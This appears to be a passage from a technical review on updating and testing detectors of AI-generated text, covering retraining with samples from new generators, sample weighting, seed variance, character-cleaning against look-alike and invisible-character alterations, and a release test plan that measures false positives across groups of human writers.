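There is little direct evidence for the obvious remedy when recall drops, which is to add some text from the new model and retrain. Mady and colleagues added 43,059 texts of their own to a training set of 1.55 million, because the public corpora had only generators from 2023 or earlier. Of these, 15,012, or about 1% of the training set, belong to the part that includes GPT-4o, Claude and Grok. They regard the additions as important but report no detector trained without them, so the effect of the additions is unknown.

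Other results are indirect. Khan and Andrews succeeded with 64 local texts, which suggests that small, well-chosen samples can matter a lot. Adding GPT-5 text only partly helped the detector in *Relational Over-Regularization*. In COLING Task 3, Pangram's team searched the training data for machine texts that its detector got badly wrong, added them along with their human counterparts, and retrained. The detector scored 99.3%, but the team's other methods may explain much of that score.

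Adding the human counterparts makes sense even if the gain is small. If the new texts come from a new domain and are all machine-written, retraining teaches the detector to flag that domain, as seems to have happened with Italian.

A small sample also needs extra weight. Suppose a developer adds 500 texts from a new model to the 381,845 machine texts of COLING Task 1. The new texts make up 0.13% of the machine class and barely affect the average loss. If training instead draws equally from 40 generators, their share rises to 2.5%, and each new text comes up about 19 times as often as before. The new texts then have a real effect on training, but the detector may start to memorise them. A developer can find out how many are needed by retraining with 0, 100, 500 and 2,000 new texts and measuring recall on fresh texts from the new model, recall on the older generators, and the false positive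 rate each time.

More data from an old source does not substitute for data from new ones. When Mady and colleagues used all of RAID for training, which gave them about six times as much RAID text as before, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.55 points on RAID but fell by 3.42 points on MAGE.

They also found that retraining can change results by chance. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in random seed, varied by up to 10.7 points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. A developer who compares one old detector with one new one could easily mistake such a difference for progress. Balanced accuracy was much steadier, varying by about 0.75 points over five runs.

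Some updates need no retraining. One of RAID's alterations replaces letters with look-alikes, and another inserts invisible characters. At a strict threshold, a detector trained on cleaned text caught only 11% of texts with the first alteration and 1% with the second. Cleaning each new text the same way before scoring raised both figures to 97%.

### Before release

After retraining, the developer must reset the threshold using human-written texts from the intended setting and keep it fixed for the following tests. Each of the first four tests changes one thing.

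| What is new | What stays the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Human texts, domains and prompt types | Machine recall for each new generator |
| Prompts | Human texts, domains and generators | Machine recall for each prompt type |
| Domain | Generators and prompt types | Machine recall and false positive rate |
| Human writers | Domain and type of task | False positive rate for each group of writers |
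| All four together | Only the detector and threshold | Machine recall and false positive rate |

The fourth test needs no machine-written texts and is the one most often missing from work on detectors. Good groups to include are second-language writers, younger students, and people who write in a plain or formulaic style.

Reliable human texts for this test are getting harder to find. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If a tester treated a random sample of crawlable pages as human, a detector with 90% recall and a true false positive rate of 1% would appear to have a false positive rate of about 22%, because almost all of the apparent false positives would be correct flags. Texts from before 2022 avoid this problem but miss recent changes in how people write. The best complement to them is writing collected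 from volunteers under supervision, even if there are only a few hundred texts.

Testing on new generators and new styles together is necessary because the combined loss of recall can't be predicted by adding the losses from separate tests. A detector may recognise text from a new generator by its formal tone, and casual text from a familiar generator by that generator's habits. Casual text from a new generator lacks both cues, so recall can fall much further than either separate test suggested.

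Developers should also avoid using the test texts to make any decision about the detector, including the choice of encoder. RoBERTa scored nine points higher than BERT on the validation texts of Mady and colleagues, but nineteen points lower on RAID's hidden test. Once a developer changes the detector in response to a test result, those texts become development data, and the next release needs new test texts.
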